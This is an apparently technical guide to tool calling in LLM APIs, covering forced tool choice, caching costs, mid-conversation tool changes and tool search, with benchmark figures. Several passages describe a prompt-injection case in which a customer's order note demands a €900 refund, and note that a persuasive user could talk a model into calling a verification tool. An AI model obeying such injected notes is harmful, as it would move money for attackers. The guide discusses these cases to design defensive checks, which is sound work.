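
For a lookup, the developer leaves `tool_choice` at `auto` and writes the requirement into the prompt, for example "Use the get_weather tool to answer". Strict mode ensures that any call fits the schema. On Sonnet 5.5 a request can have at most 20 strict tools, so a developer with more tools has to choose which ones need strict mode. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that strict mode isn't available on these models for organisations that manage their own encryption keys. Those organisations have to check the arguments in their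 own code.

Sometimes an application requires a tool call that the user hasn't asked for. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* gives the example of an electronics shop whose customer asks whether they can return headphones they have opened. The shop wants the model to check its help centre before answering any policy question, so it adds a system message after the customer's question, stating that the application requires a call to `search_help_center` and that the model must begin with it. Since nothing earlier in the conversation changes, the prompt cache remains valid.

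The message stays in the history on later requests. On Fable 5.1, a feature still in testing lets the developer limit it to the current turn. The application keeps sending the message, but once the customer writes again, the API no longer shows it to the model or charges for it. This is close to the old setting, which applied to one request at a time.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 follows explicit tool instructions "reliably", but gives no rate. According to the migration guide for Sonnet 5.5, the model can answer without calling the tool. Even if the model followed such an instruction 99% of the time, a shop with 1,000 daily conversations would send about ten replies a day without a lookup.

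The shop's code can catch these cases by checking each response for the required call before showing the customer anything. If the call is missing, the code can send the request again with a firmer instruction or pass the conversation to an employee. A second attempt won't always help, because whatever led the model to skip the lookup is still in the conversation.

If the customer has picked the order from a menu, the shop's code can look it up before the model runs and put the result in the prompt. This is more dependable than forcing a call to `get_order`, because it works on every model and always looks up the right order, whereas a forced call guarantees only that the model looks up some order.

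Anthropic's sample message ends by telling the model not to reply with text only. If the shop copied this for `get_order`, the model might again invent an order number when a customer hasn't given one. Unlike the old setting, the message can include an exception to avoid this, such as "if the customer has not given an order number, ask for it".

### Forced calls and reasoning at other vendors

The conflict is narrower in Kimi, whose API returns an error if a developer names a specific function while thinking is on. The Kimi K3 documentation calls this a current incompatibility without explaining it, and mentions no such problem with `required`. To force a specific tool with thinking on, a developer could use `required` and send only that tool in the request.

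OpenAI appears to allow forced tool choice with reasoning. Developers can't switch off reasoning on GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's function calling guide, which uses that model in its examples, still lists `required` and the named function as options, with no exception for reasoning models.

OpenAI hasn't described how it enforces these settings on GPT-6. The separate channels in the harmony format of its open models suggest that the software could let the model finish reasoning before forcing the call. Anthropic's API puts a forced call at the very start of the response, which is why forcing conflicts with reasoning there.

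Google's function calling guide still offers `ANY`, and its `VALIDATED` mode is close to what Anthropic now recommends, `auto` with strict tools.

### Refusing, asking and acting

With `auto`, a model that receives a suspicious request can decline it, ask a question or call a harmless tool. Forcing a specific tool removes these options. Suppose the shop's code always forces `issue_refund` after `get_order`, and the note on order 4417 demands €900. Even if the model recognises the note as an attack, it has to produce a refund call and can resist only through the arguments, for instance by entering an amount of zero. Researchers have found that forced calls also weakened refusals in some models.

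On models that accept forcing, `any` is safer than `tool` if the list includes a tool the model can call when none of the others is appropriate. The shop could add a tool that hands the conversation to an employee. The model would still have to call a tool, but calling that one wouldn't move any money.

`none` prevents the model from calling tools, and it still works on the models that reject forced calls. If the shop requests a summary of the note on order 4417 with `none`, the note can't trigger a refund or an email in that response. The model might still repeat the note's claims, for example by telling the customer that €900 is on its way. If the note is still in the conversation when the shop returns to `auto`, the note could trigger a tool call then.

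## Applications that change the tool set between turns

The shop may not want its support agent to have `issue_refund` until the customer has logged in. In dynamic tool use, the application can add the tool once its own code has checked the login, and remove it after the refund. For a long time this was expensive, because changing the tool list meant editing the start of the prompt.

### What an edit to the tool list costs

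A prompt cache can reuse stored computation only up to the first difference between a new request and a recent one, because what the model computes for each token depends on all the tokens before it. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching*, tool definitions come first in Claude's prompts, so editing one invalidates the entire cache, but turning web search on or off leaves the cached tool definitions intact.

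The match has to be exact to the byte. Anthropic's *Cache diagnostics* warns that reordering the tools can invalidate the cache without an error message. The only sign would be that the number of tokens read from the cache had dropped to zero.

Suppose an agent on Claude Fable 5.1 has built up a prompt of 100,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a million input tokens at $10 fresh and $0.25 from the cache. The input for the next request therefore costs 2.5 cents if the cache matches, and $1.00 if the application has just edited a tool. For later requests to read the new version cheaply, the application must store it in the cache. This costs 1.25 times the fresh price for five minutes of storage or twice the fresh price for an hour, which brings the total for the edited request to $1.25 or $2.00.

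Prices have since fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the newest model at $8 for fresh input and $0.20 for cached input, and in October Anthropic halved the price of cached input on Sonnet 5.5. The table shows what 100,000 input tokens cost now. The last figure for Fable 5.2 is an estimate based on the usual price multiplier for storing input in the cache.

| Model | From the cache | Fresh | Fresh and stored for five minutes |
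|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $0.025 | $1.00 | $1.25 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.02 | $0.80 | $1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.02 | $0.40 | $0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.01 | $0.20 | $0.25 |

A long task of fifty 100,000-token requests costs $1.25 on Fable 5.1 if all the tokens come from the cache, and $50 if the tool list changes with every request.

The shop's conversations are much shorter. A 3,000-token prompt on Opus 5.5 costs 1.2 cents uncached and 0.06 cents cached, so changing the tool set once after a login adds little cost. If the customer takes more than five minutes to log in, the short-lived cache has expired anyway.

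### Restricting the choice and leaving the list alone

Manus is a general-purpose agent that works in its own virtual machine. It makes about 50 tool calls in a typical task and reads about 100 tokens for every token it writes, so most of the tokens it processes are input that could be cached. Ji (2025) reports in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* that the Manus team tried loading tools on demand, then abandoned the approach and adopted a rule against adding or removing tools in the middle of a task unless absolutely necessary.

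One reason was cost. The other was that the conversation still contained calls to tools the prompt no longer defined, which often led the model to violate schemas or invent actions. Ji gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem was or whether newer models still have it.

Manus now keeps every tool definition in the prompt and limits which tools the model can choose with a state machine, a program that tracks the stage of the task and the tools each stage allows. The software masks the tokens that would select a forbidden tool. Strict mode masks tokens in the same way, but it constrains a tool's arguments instead of its name.

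Manus also chose tool names that make the restriction easy to apply. All browser tools start with `browser_` and all command-line tools with `shell_`. If the application writes the beginning of the model's answer up to and including `browser_`, the model can only complete the name of a browser tool, and no software has to compute a new mask for each token.

This shortcut forces a call, so it suits only stages where the model should not reply in prose. It also depends on prefilling the model's message, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 and some other recent models do not support. Developers who run open models can still use it.

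Masking can make the model call a tool that it would otherwise be unlikely to choose. Suppose a customer who hasn't logged in asks for a refund, and the model opens a tool call. Without masking, it would write `issue_refund` with a probability of 0.90, `get_order` with 0.07 and `send_email` with 0.03. If the software masks `issue_refund` only after the call is opened, the other two probabilities rise to 0.70 and 0.30, and three in ten of these calls send an unnecessary email. The shop should therefore also state in the prompt that refunds require a login, so that the model asks the customer to log in and rarely opens the call.

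OpenAI offers a restriction of this kind through its `allowed_tools` setting. The application sends the same full list of tools in every request and names the subset that the model may call. OpenAI recommends the setting for developers who want to vary the available tools but keep the savings from caching. The shop would allow `get_order` and `send_email` before the login and all three tools afterwards. OpenAI doesn't say whether it enforces the subset by masking tokens.

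Claude has no equivalent setting, and any change to its `tool_choice` costs the cached messages, which make up most of a long conversation.

### Appending tool changes to the conversation

Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes a feature, which developers have been able to test since 24 July 2026, that puts tool changes at the end of the prompt. The application declares all its tools in the first request and never edits that list. To change what is available, it appends a system message containing a `tool_addition` or `tool_removal` block that names a tool. The change applies from that point on.

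Everything before the new message stays the same, so the cache still matches. A 200-token message costs 0.2 cents on Fable 5.1, while editing the list in the example above costs at least $1.00.

The model can use every declared tool from the start, except those the developer marks with `defer_loading: true`, which are withheld until a system message adds them. A system message that changes the tool set must follow a user message or a tool result, and the model's next response must come immediately after it. The application can't put this message between a tool call and its result, so the tool set never changes while a call is pending.

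A tool change lasts until the application reverses it, because Anthropic doesn't allow tool changes in the system messages that expire after one turn. To offer a tool for only one turn, the application has to add it and then remove it.

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic extended the feature to tools that were unknown at the start. The `tool_addition` block can now contain a complete definition. If the name already belongs to a tool of the same type, the new definition replaces the old one from that point on.

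This lets the shop restrict `order_id` to the customer's own orders without losing the cache. Every conversation can begin with the same general `get_order`, and after the customer logs in, the application sends a version that lists that customer's order IDs. In strict mode, the API would presumably still need time to process each new schema.

Anthropic advises developers to keep tools they know about in the original list and to leave at least one of them available from the start. If the application defers all the tools in that list, the first appended definition causes a full cache miss. Up to 10,000 appended tools can be available at once, and their definitions can total up to 4 MB.

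Claude follows system messages as instructions from the developer, so Anthropic warns against copying web pages, tool results or other outside text into them. Tool descriptions written by someone else deserve the same caution. The feature can add all of an MCP server's tools at once, and the server's operator writes their descriptions.

OpenAI has a similar item called `additional_tools`, which its *Tool search* recommends only for advanced uses. The item holds complete tool definitions, and the model can use those tools only after the item appears in the conversation. An application that manages the conversation history itself has to keep the item in that position.

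Removing a tool is more awkward there. The developer can disable a tool that a search has loaded by deleting it from the item that loaded it, but this breaks the cache from that point on. Leaving the tool out of `allowed_tools` avoids the edit.

Appending should also reduce the confusion that Ji described. The original definition stays in the prompt after a `tool_removal`, so earlier calls to the tool still make sense. Anthropic has published no measurements of how often models try to call a removed tool.

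### Rebuilding the list for every request

Codex CLI, OpenAI's open-source coding agent, rebuilds its tool list before every request to the model. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, found this by reading the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Each rebuild picks up changes in connected MCP servers, newly enabled connectors and tools added during the session.

Rebuilding the tool list doesn't invalidate the cache if the result is identical. But many programming languages don't guarantee the order in which they write the fields of a JSON object, as Ji points out, so two lists with the same content can differ as text. Code that rebuilds the list should put tools and fields in a fixed order. If a tool has changed, the application pays for the whole prompt again, unless it sends the change as an appended message.

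Rombaut sorts the 13 agents by when their tools can change:

| When the tools can change | Agents |
|---|---|
| Never | Aider, Agentless, mini-swe-agent, DARS-Agent, Moatless Tools |
| Between phases of the work | AutoCodeRover, Prometheus |
| Only at the start, through configuration | SWE-agent, OpenHands |
| Before every request | Codex CLI |
| During the session, through servers, plugins or an outside program | Gemini CLI, Cline, OpenCode |

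Rombaut also counts AutoCodeRover among the agents with a fixed set, which makes six, because its tools within each phase never change.

The four agents whose tools can change at any time are all interactive programs for developers. The only other interactive agent in the study, Aider, gives the model no tools. The remaining eight are built for, or derived from, work on a benchmark of software bugs. This division makes sense because a person may connect a new server halfway through a session, while a benchmark task doesn't usually require new tools.

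Prometheus has 17 tools but offers the model only a few at each step. The step that edits files gets five file tools, one step in reproducing a bug gets only `read_file`, and the step that checks a fix gets only `run_command`. AutoCodeRover gives the model eight search tools while it looks for the faulty code. The model then writes the repair as text in a separate phase, without any tools.

Limiting a model's tools at one step rules out only the actions that the remaining tools can't perform. AutoCodeRover's search tools can't change anything. In Prometheus, the step that checks a fix has no editing tool, but it does have a general command-line tool, which can usually change files too.

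An application can also avoid the caching problem by running each phase as a new conversation, which has no cached history to lose. It then has to pass on whatever the next phase needs. AutoCodeRover, for example, passes the code it found to the phase that writes the repair.

Rombaut did not measure cost or success, so the study doesn't show which approach works best. It covers versions from early 2026, before Anthropic introduced appended tool changes, and leaves out closed-source agents such as Claude Code. Anthropic explains that Claude Code adds new content at the end of the prompt and, because of the cache, applies some settings only after a restart.

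### Edited tool lists and the prefix check

On recent Claude models, editing the tool list can make the next request fail. Claude's API returns the model's thinking as encrypted blocks, and the application sends them back so that the model can build on its earlier reasoning. The API now checks that the system prompt, tools and messages before each block have not changed since the model produced that block.

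In the shop, the check would work like this:

1. The application sends a request with two tools, `get_order` and `send_email`. The model thinks, then calls `get_order`.
2. The customer logs in. The application adds `issue_refund` to the list and sends the next request, including the thinking block from the first step.
3. The API finds three tools where there had been two. It rejects the request with the message "The block is bound to a different conversation".

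If the application had declared `issue_refund` as a deferred tool at the start and appended a `tool_addition`, the request would have gone through.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the check is meant to prevent distillation, here meaning training another model on Claude's output, which Anthropic prohibits. Someone who rewrites the earlier part of a conversation can trick Claude into revealing the encrypted reasoning in a later block. Anthropic acknowledges that such edits also have legitimate uses and lists changing tools during a session among the practices that may need adjustment.

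On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to all accounts. A shop with an older account could therefore rebuild its tool list on Fable 5.1 without errors, then start getting them after switching to Fable 5.2.

Developers can have the API drop the affected blocks instead of rejecting the request. The model then continues without the reasoning in them, which can make it write many more tokens, so Anthropic recommends dropping blocks only while developers fix their code. To help find the problem, Anthropic suggests running a session with dropping switched on and logging which blocks the API removes.

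For an application that edits its tool list, the check matters more than the price, because the shop has to deal with a rejected request but could ignore an extra cent of input on a short conversation.

### A refund tool that appears after the login

The shop can build the refund flow on Claude with appended changes:

1. The first request declares `get_order`, `send_email` and `issue_refund`, the last with `defer_loading: true`. The system prompt states that refunds require a login.
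2. The customer asks for a refund on order 4417. The model has no refund tool, so it asks the customer to log in.
3. The shop's login code checks the password and records the result in the customer's session. The model takes no part in this.
4. When the customer next writes, the application appends the system message below.
5. The model looks up the price and calls `issue_refund` for €39.
6. The shop's code checks the call against the session and the order, then sends the money.
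7. The application returns the result and appends a `tool_removal` for `issue_refund`.

```json
{
  "role": "system",
  "content": [
    {"type": "tool_addition",
     "tool": {"type": "tool_reference", "name": "issue_refund"}},
    {"type": "text",
     "text": "The customer has logged in. Order 4417 belongs to their account."}
  ]
}
```

Ordinary code has to make the decision in the third step. If the shop instead gave the model a `mark_as_verified` tool, a persuasive customer could talk the model into calling it, and the model would then get the refund tool.

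If the shop uses tool search, the model might find `issue_refund` before the login, because `defer_loading` also marks the tools that a search can load. The shop can avoid this by leaving the tool out of the first request and appending its full definition after the login.

The sixth step is the one that protects the money:

```python
def issue_refund(session, order_id, amount):
    if not session.logged_in:
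        return "Refused: the customer must log in first."
    order = orders.get(order_id)
    if order is None or order.customer != session.customer:
        return "Refused: this order is not in the customer's account."
    if not 0 < amount <= order.price - order.refunded:
        return "Refused: the amount exceeds what remains to be refunded."
    return send_refund(order, amount)
```

If the login code works, this function cannot issue a refund before a login, whatever the model writes. The function also limits each refund to what the customer paid, minus any earlier refunds, so it rejects the €900 refund in the malicious note.

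The checks don't establish that the customer deserves the refund. The customer wrote the note on order 4417 and can log in like anyone else. If the customer requests €39 in the note instead of €900, the call passes every check, even if the kettle works. To catch a false claim, the shop would need an employee's approval or proof of the damage.

### Hiding a tool, masking it and refusing to run it

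The refund flow hides `issue_refund` before the login and has code that would refuse to run it. Masking would be a third safeguard. They act at different points:

| Method | Does the model have the definition? | Can the model write the call? | What stops the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | No | Yes, if it guesses or copies the name | Nothing, unless the application also checks |
| Masking | Yes | No, while the mask applies | The software that generates the tokens |
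| Refusing to run | Either way | Yes | The shop's own code |

A model can call a tool that it hasn't been offered. When2Call (Ross et al.) found that models often called invented tools when they had none. A customer who knows the name `issue_refund` could also prompt a call to it by writing the name in a message.

The application's code may then run the call. OpenAI's sample code looks up each function by name and raises an error if it finds no match. The shop's program would find `issue_refund`, because it needs the function for logged-in customers. Unless the program also checked the session, it would run the hidden tool.

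Removing a tool during a conversation doesn't fully hide it from the model, because its definition remains in the cached part of the prompt. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the API blocks calls to a removed tool or only tells the model that the tool is gone, so the application should keep its own record of available tools and reject calls to any others.

The methods also affect the model's replies to the customer. If the shop hides `issue_refund` without mentioning logins in the prompt, the model may tell the customer that it can't arrange refunds. With masking, the model can read the definition and may promise a refund that it can't yet issue. When the code rejects a call, the model receives the reason and can ask the customer to log in, but this takes one more round.

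Hiding and masking happen in the vendor's software, and how they work can change when the model or API changes. The shop controls the refusal and can test it without running a model, for instance by calling `issue_refund` with a session that isn't logged in.

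## Tool search, where the model loads tools from a catalogue

The shop's refund flow works because the shop's code can determine which tool to add and when. An agent connected to a company's mail, code and ticket systems may need any of several hundred tools, and its developer can't predict which ones it will need for the next request. With tool search, the application marks most tools as deferred, and the model searches for the ones it needs.

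### The size of the list

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gave these counts for five common MCP servers:

| Server | Tools | Tokens of definitions |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 35 | about 26,000 |
| Slack | 11 | about 21,000 |
| Sentry | 5 | about 3,000 |
| Grafana | 5 | about 3,000 |
| Splunk | 2 | about 2,000 |

The 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has written anything. A Slack tool takes up about 1,900 tokens and a GitHub tool about 740, so the total depends on which tools are loaded as well as how many. Jira, a ticket system, would add 17,000 tokens, and Anthropic has seen tool definitions reach 134,000 tokens in its own work.

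A prompt cache makes such a list cheap to resend, but the list still takes up the same space in the context window. In *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) describe a catalogue of about 8,200 tools whose definitions total 1.76 million tokens, too many to fit in a million-token window. They work for Arcade, the company that runs this catalogue and sells access to it.

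A long list also makes it harder for the model to choose the right tool. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude gets worse at this once it has more than 30 to 50 tools, though Anthropic gives no measurements with this figure. OpenAI suggests fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, as a soft guideline. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

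### Accuracy against the number of tools

Independent tests mostly confirm that long tool lists hurt performance, but the size of the effect varies widely. Performance falls most steeply in small models. In *RGFC*, Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) gave six open models that run locally the same requests with lists of 5 to 3,000 tools. A call passed if it named a tool on the list, matched that tool's schema and used only values that the request supported.

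| Source of the requests | Passed with up to 50 tools | Passed with 100 or more |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 62.6% | 9.1% |
| Glaive | 65.4% | 24.4% |
| Tool-Call-Data | 64.9% | 13.3% |

A call to the wrong tool could pass this check as long as the tool was on the list, so the models were failing at something easier than choosing the right tool. Hundreds of definitions also make the prompt very long, and the test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of having more tools to choose from. Letting the models retry up to 15 times, told only that the call was wrong, raised the average pass rate from 43.8% to 58.6% but used roughly ten times as many tokens.

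Larger models have less trouble with long tool lists. In *TRACER* (2026), three of four models did better with a method that showed them only 5 of 128 tools than with the full list, and GPT-5.4 gained 4.7 points. Grok-4 did 0.3 points better with the full list, a difference well within the noise. On a banking benchmark, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 both chose tools better from the full list, by 3.4 and 2.1 points over the best short-list method. *JTPRO* (2026) found that going from 500 to 1,000 tools mainly made models worse at choosing the right tool. When they chose the right one, they still filled in most of the arguments correctly.

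A shorter list of tools makes the model's choice easier but is more likely to omit the right tool. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 120 test requests and 370 functions from BFCL. A search program ranked the functions, and the model had to choose one from the top of the ranking.

| Functions shown | Right one on the list | Chosen when on the list | Right choice overall |
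|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average, varying by request | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Repantis and colleagues emphasise the third column, where the shorter list does better. That comparison is biased towards short lists, because a short list contains the right function mainly when the request is easy. On the 23 requests where the search program had ranked the right function second to fifth, the model chose correctly 60.9% of the time from five functions. The varying list included the right function for only 62.3% of these requests. The model chose correctly 76.8% of the time when the function was included, or about 48% of the time overall. Some of the errors may not matter in practice, since the 370 functions include near-duplicates such as `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`.

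For a strong model, then, leaving out the right tool can cost more than showing a few extra ones.

### A search in Claude's API

Suppose the shop has connected its courier, warehouse and accounting systems to its support agent, which now has 400 tools. A customer wants order 4452 delivered to a neighbour.

1. The application sends all 400 definitions and a search tool. It sets `defer_loading: true` on every tool except the search tool and the few that the agent uses most. Anthropic recommends keeping three to five tools loaded and allows up to 10,000 deferred ones.
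2. The API puts only the search tool and the loaded tools into the context window.
3. The model finds no tool there for changing a delivery, so it writes a search query.
4. Anthropic's servers compare the query with the names, descriptions, argument names and argument descriptions of the tools. They return references to at most five tools, unless the model has asked for a different number.
5. The API expands each reference into the full definition at that point in the conversation, which leaves the prompt cache intact.
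6. The model calls the tool it has found, and the shop's code runs it.

The search and the call can arrive in the same response:

```json
[
  {"type": "server_tool_use", "id": "srvtoolu_01",
   "name": "tool_search_tool_regex",
   "input": {"pattern": "redirect|delivery.*address"}},

  {"type": "tool_search_tool_result", "tool_use_id": "srvtoolu_01",
   "content": {
     "type": "tool_search_tool_search_result",
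     "tool_references": [
       {"type": "tool_reference", "tool_name": "courier_redirect_parcel"}
     ]}},

  {"type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_02",
   "name": "courier_redirect_parcel",
   "input": {"order_id": "4452", "address": "12 Mill Lane"}}
]
```

On the next request, the application sends the same catalogue and keeps the search results in the history. The model can then reuse the courier tool without another search.

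Developers choose between two kinds of query. In the example the model wrote a regular expression, in which `|` means "or" and `.*` stands for any text in between. The alternative is BM25, a standard formula for ranking texts by the words they share with a query:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f(w,d)\,(k+1)}{f(w,d)+k\left(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar{d}\right)}$$

Here $f(w,d)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the text $d$, $|d|$ is the length of the text, $\bar{d}$ is the average length, and $k$ and $b$ are constants. The term $\text{IDF}(w)$ is larger for words that few texts contain, so a match on "courier" counts for more than a match on "order", which appears in half the shop's definitions. Each repeat of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and matches in long descriptions count for less.

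Both methods match words, so they fail when the query and the description use different ones. In one benchmark that Repantis and colleagues used, the right tool for a question about "time dilation" had a name like `reflect_notes`. BM25 ranked the right tool first for only 33% of the queries in that benchmark, while two programs based on embeddings did so for 57% and 60%. Embeddings turn each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A developer can replace Anthropic's search with an embedding-based one by writing a custom tool that returns references in the same format.

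Claude can't see the names of the deferred tools, so it may not search when it should. Anthropic recommends naming the available tool categories in the system prompt. The shop could write that the agent can search for courier, warehouse and accounting tools.

### Namespaces in OpenAI's API

OpenAI organises the catalogue into namespaces, which are named groups of functions with a shared description. The model sees the name and description of every namespace from the start, but not the deferred functions inside. If the shop puts its delivery functions into a namespace called `courier`, the exchange goes like this:

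1. The model reads the overview and returns a `tool_search_call` that names the path `courier`.
2. OpenAI's servers add a `tool_search_output` with the full definitions of the functions they have loaded.
3. The model returns a `function_call` that names both the function and its namespace.

The model can load several namespaces in one search. A developer can also defer a function that belongs to no namespace, but the model still sees its name and description, and only the argument schema stays out of the context window. OpenAI recommends namespaces or MCP servers because they save more tokens and because it trained its models mainly to search them. It advises keeping each namespace to fewer than ten functions.

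Claude's search queries have to match words in tool definitions that it hasn't loaded. OpenAI's models have descriptions of the namespaces that group the tools, but these descriptions take up context. With fewer than ten functions per namespace, a catalogue of 8,200 tools would need more than 820 namespaces, whose descriptions would take up about 25,000 tokens at 30 tokens each. A catalogue of 400 tools would need only about 40 namespaces.

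### Catalogues that nobody can review in advance

In both searches, the application declares the whole catalogue in its request. The shop can read all 400 definitions before the first customer writes and work out the worst each tool could do, as it did with its original three. This is much more work, particularly if the shop also checks combinations, since 400 tools form 79,800 pairs. But the list is finite, and the model can only load tools that are on it.

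A custom search on Claude keeps this property. If the search returns a reference to a tool that the request doesn't define, the API rejects the request.

OpenAI also lets the application run the search. The model returns a `tool_search_call` with arguments that the developer has defined, such as a `goal` field, and stops. The application finds suitable tools by any method and returns their full definitions, which may include tools that were not in the original request. This helps when the right tools depend on the project or the customer, for example when a software company lets each client register its own tools.

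Before launch, a reviewer can examine the search code and the rules for who may register a tool, but not the definitions registered later. OpenAI calls this an advanced workflow and tells developers to validate the returned schemas and expose only trusted definitions. The application could compare each definition with an approved copy before returning it, which would in effect restore the declared catalogue. Even a declared catalogue can change after the review if it includes MCP servers, because their operators can alter the definitions.

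Arcade's catalogue can change daily. Its system limits each search to an approved list of tools before ranking them, and checks every call against that list and the user's consent. A new tool in the public catalogue therefore doesn't reach an agent just because it matches the query well.

### What search saves

In an example from Anthropic's 2025 announcement, an agent with more than 50 MCP tools used about 77,000 tokens before it did any work. With tool search it used 8,700, including 500 for the search tool and about 3,000 for the three to five tools it loaded. Anthropic says tool search typically reduces the tokens used for tool definitions by over 85%.

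It also reported higher accuracy on what it calls MCP evaluations:

| Model | All tools loaded | With tool search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 49% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 88.1% |

Tool search cut the error rate roughly in half for Opus 4 and by about two fifths for Opus 4.5. Anthropic ran the tests internally on "large tool libraries" and didn't publish the number of tools or tasks, or what counted as success, so outsiders can't tell whether the gain came from better choices or from more room in the context window. Both models are several generations old. Partee and colleagues found no published evaluation of OpenAI's tool search.

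In their own tests of Arcade's system, which has its own search tool, searching improved accuracy less with newer models. They ran the same office workflows, across services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, once with a fixed list of 100 tools and once with a search over those tools. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Luna, completed 276 of 327 sessions with the search and 273 with the fixed list. Claude Code with Sonnet 5 completed 74 of 81 with the search and 76 with the fixed list. The fixed list was at least twice as long as Anthropic's threshold but did not visibly reduce how many sessions these agents completed.

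The search did save money, though much less than the token counts suggest:

| Agent | Change in input tokens | Change in total bill |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | −17.2% | −5.5% |
| Claude Code | −39.6% | −21.8% |

Most of the tokens that search removes would have come from the cache at about a tenth of the usual price. The Codex saving is small enough that it could be due to chance. In the Claude Code runs, Arcade's system also kept large tool results out of the conversation, so search alone can't account for the whole 21.8% saving.

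Each search adds a round in which the model rereads the conversation. Compared with using the fixed list, Codex workflows used 28% less input with one search, 32% more with three, and 44% more with four or more. On short lookups with catalogues of 8 to 37 tools, search increased the input by 22%. Partee and colleagues estimate that a fixed list is cheaper below about 25 to 28 tools. Anthropic recommends considering tool search when there are ten or more tools or when their definitions exceed 10,000 tokens.

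### Finding every tool a task needs

A tool search can find one relevant tool but miss others the agent needs to finish its task. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*, Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested an embedding search on 140 queries and 121 tools from five MCP servers. With three results per query, the search found at least one relevant tool for 97.1% of the queries, but only 59.6% of all the relevant tools. Returning ten results raised the share of relevant tools found to 90.6%.

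If a task needs $m$ tools and the search finds each one with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance of finding them all is

$$P(\text{all found}) = r^m$$

With $r=0.9$ and four tools this is $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, so about a third of these tasks lack at least one tool. For 90% of the tasks to have all four, $r$ would have to be about 0.974. In practice, misses often occur together because they have a common cause, such as a vague request, so the share of tasks with all their tools can be higher than the formula gives.

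The tools that a search misses are often ones the user never mentioned. *Beyond Single-Shot* (Fang and Glass, 2026) gives the example of the request "Modify password". `ModifyPassword` needs a security token that only `GetUserToken` can supply, but a search for the user's words returns `ForgotPassword`, `ModifyAgenda` and `OpenBankAccount`, and not `GetUserToken`. Such dependencies are common. In the toolkits that Arcade optimised itself, 504 of 1,181 tools need an identifier that only an earlier call can produce.

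Fang and Glass trained a small model to split a request into steps, search for tools for each step and adjust its queries to the results. They tested it on ToolRet, a public benchmark with about 44,000 tools. On kinds of tasks the model hadn't seen in training, the share of requests with every needed tool in the top ten results rose from 27.0% to 35.8%. Arcade's system reached 45.2% on the same benchmark, compared with 28.8% for BM25, but its test used a different set-up, so its scores can't be compared directly with Fang and Glass's.

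The scores are low partly because the catalogue is so large. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), every method did worse as the catalogue grew from 4,000 to 8,000 and then 16,000 tools. Tool search moves part of the choice from the model to the search program, and a larger catalogue makes that choice harder because it contains more near-duplicates. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) describes how variants of one thermodynamic calculator, with slightly different assumptions, can push the right one out of the results.

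An agent can sometimes succeed without the expected tools. Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SING*, collected 7,471 tools from 779 MCP servers and linked them in a graph of the goals they serve. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that span several servers, their search put at least one of the expected servers in its first five results for 31.7% of the tasks, and all of them for 5.4%. The agent still completed 40.2% of the tasks, because it could search again as it worked and other servers sometimes offered equivalent tools. Given the right servers from the start, it completed 65.2%. On another benchmark, MCP-Universe, the agent scored higher with search (45.1%) than when it was given the right servers (40.3%). Shi and colleagues suggest this is because the search left out those servers' irrelevant tools.

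### Searching more than once

The largest measured gains come from letting the model revise its search. *FitText* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for this with a customer who wants a refund for a cancelled flight. A search using the customer's words finds `IssueRefund`, but the call fails without details from the booking, flight-status and policy tools. An agent that can search again after the failure finds those tools and then returns to the refund.

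They compared five ways of searching 16,464 APIs on 765 tasks:

| Search method | Qwen3.6 35B | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, with the user's own words | 25.9% | 51.6% | 57.6% |
| Once, with the model's description of the tool it needs | 33.5% | 57.7% | 62.1% |
| Repeatedly, revising that description | 35.2% | 60.2% | 70.7% |
| Several different descriptions at once, combined by vote | 35.4% | 61.2% | 77.6% |
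| Several descriptions over several rounds, keeping and recombining the best | 41.9% | 70.2% | 84.3% |

Repeated search helped the agent recover after starting with a wrong tool, but barely changed how often it started with one. In one group of tasks that needed several tools, when GPT-5.4 mini started with a wrong tool and couldn't search again, the right tool was among the results in only about 7% of cases. With the full method, this rose to 83%.

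GPT-5.4 mini also judged whether each task had succeeded, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The commercial APIs don't work like the first row. Claude writes its own query and can search again, which is closer to the second and third rows. The extra searches added almost no waiting time because Zheng and colleagues ran them in parallel, but they still use tokens.

In the arithmetic above, a second independent attempt at each missing tool would raise $r$ from 0.9 to 0.99 and the chance of finding all four tools from 66% to 96%. The attempts are independent only if the model changes how it searches, because the same query over the same catalogue returns the same tools.

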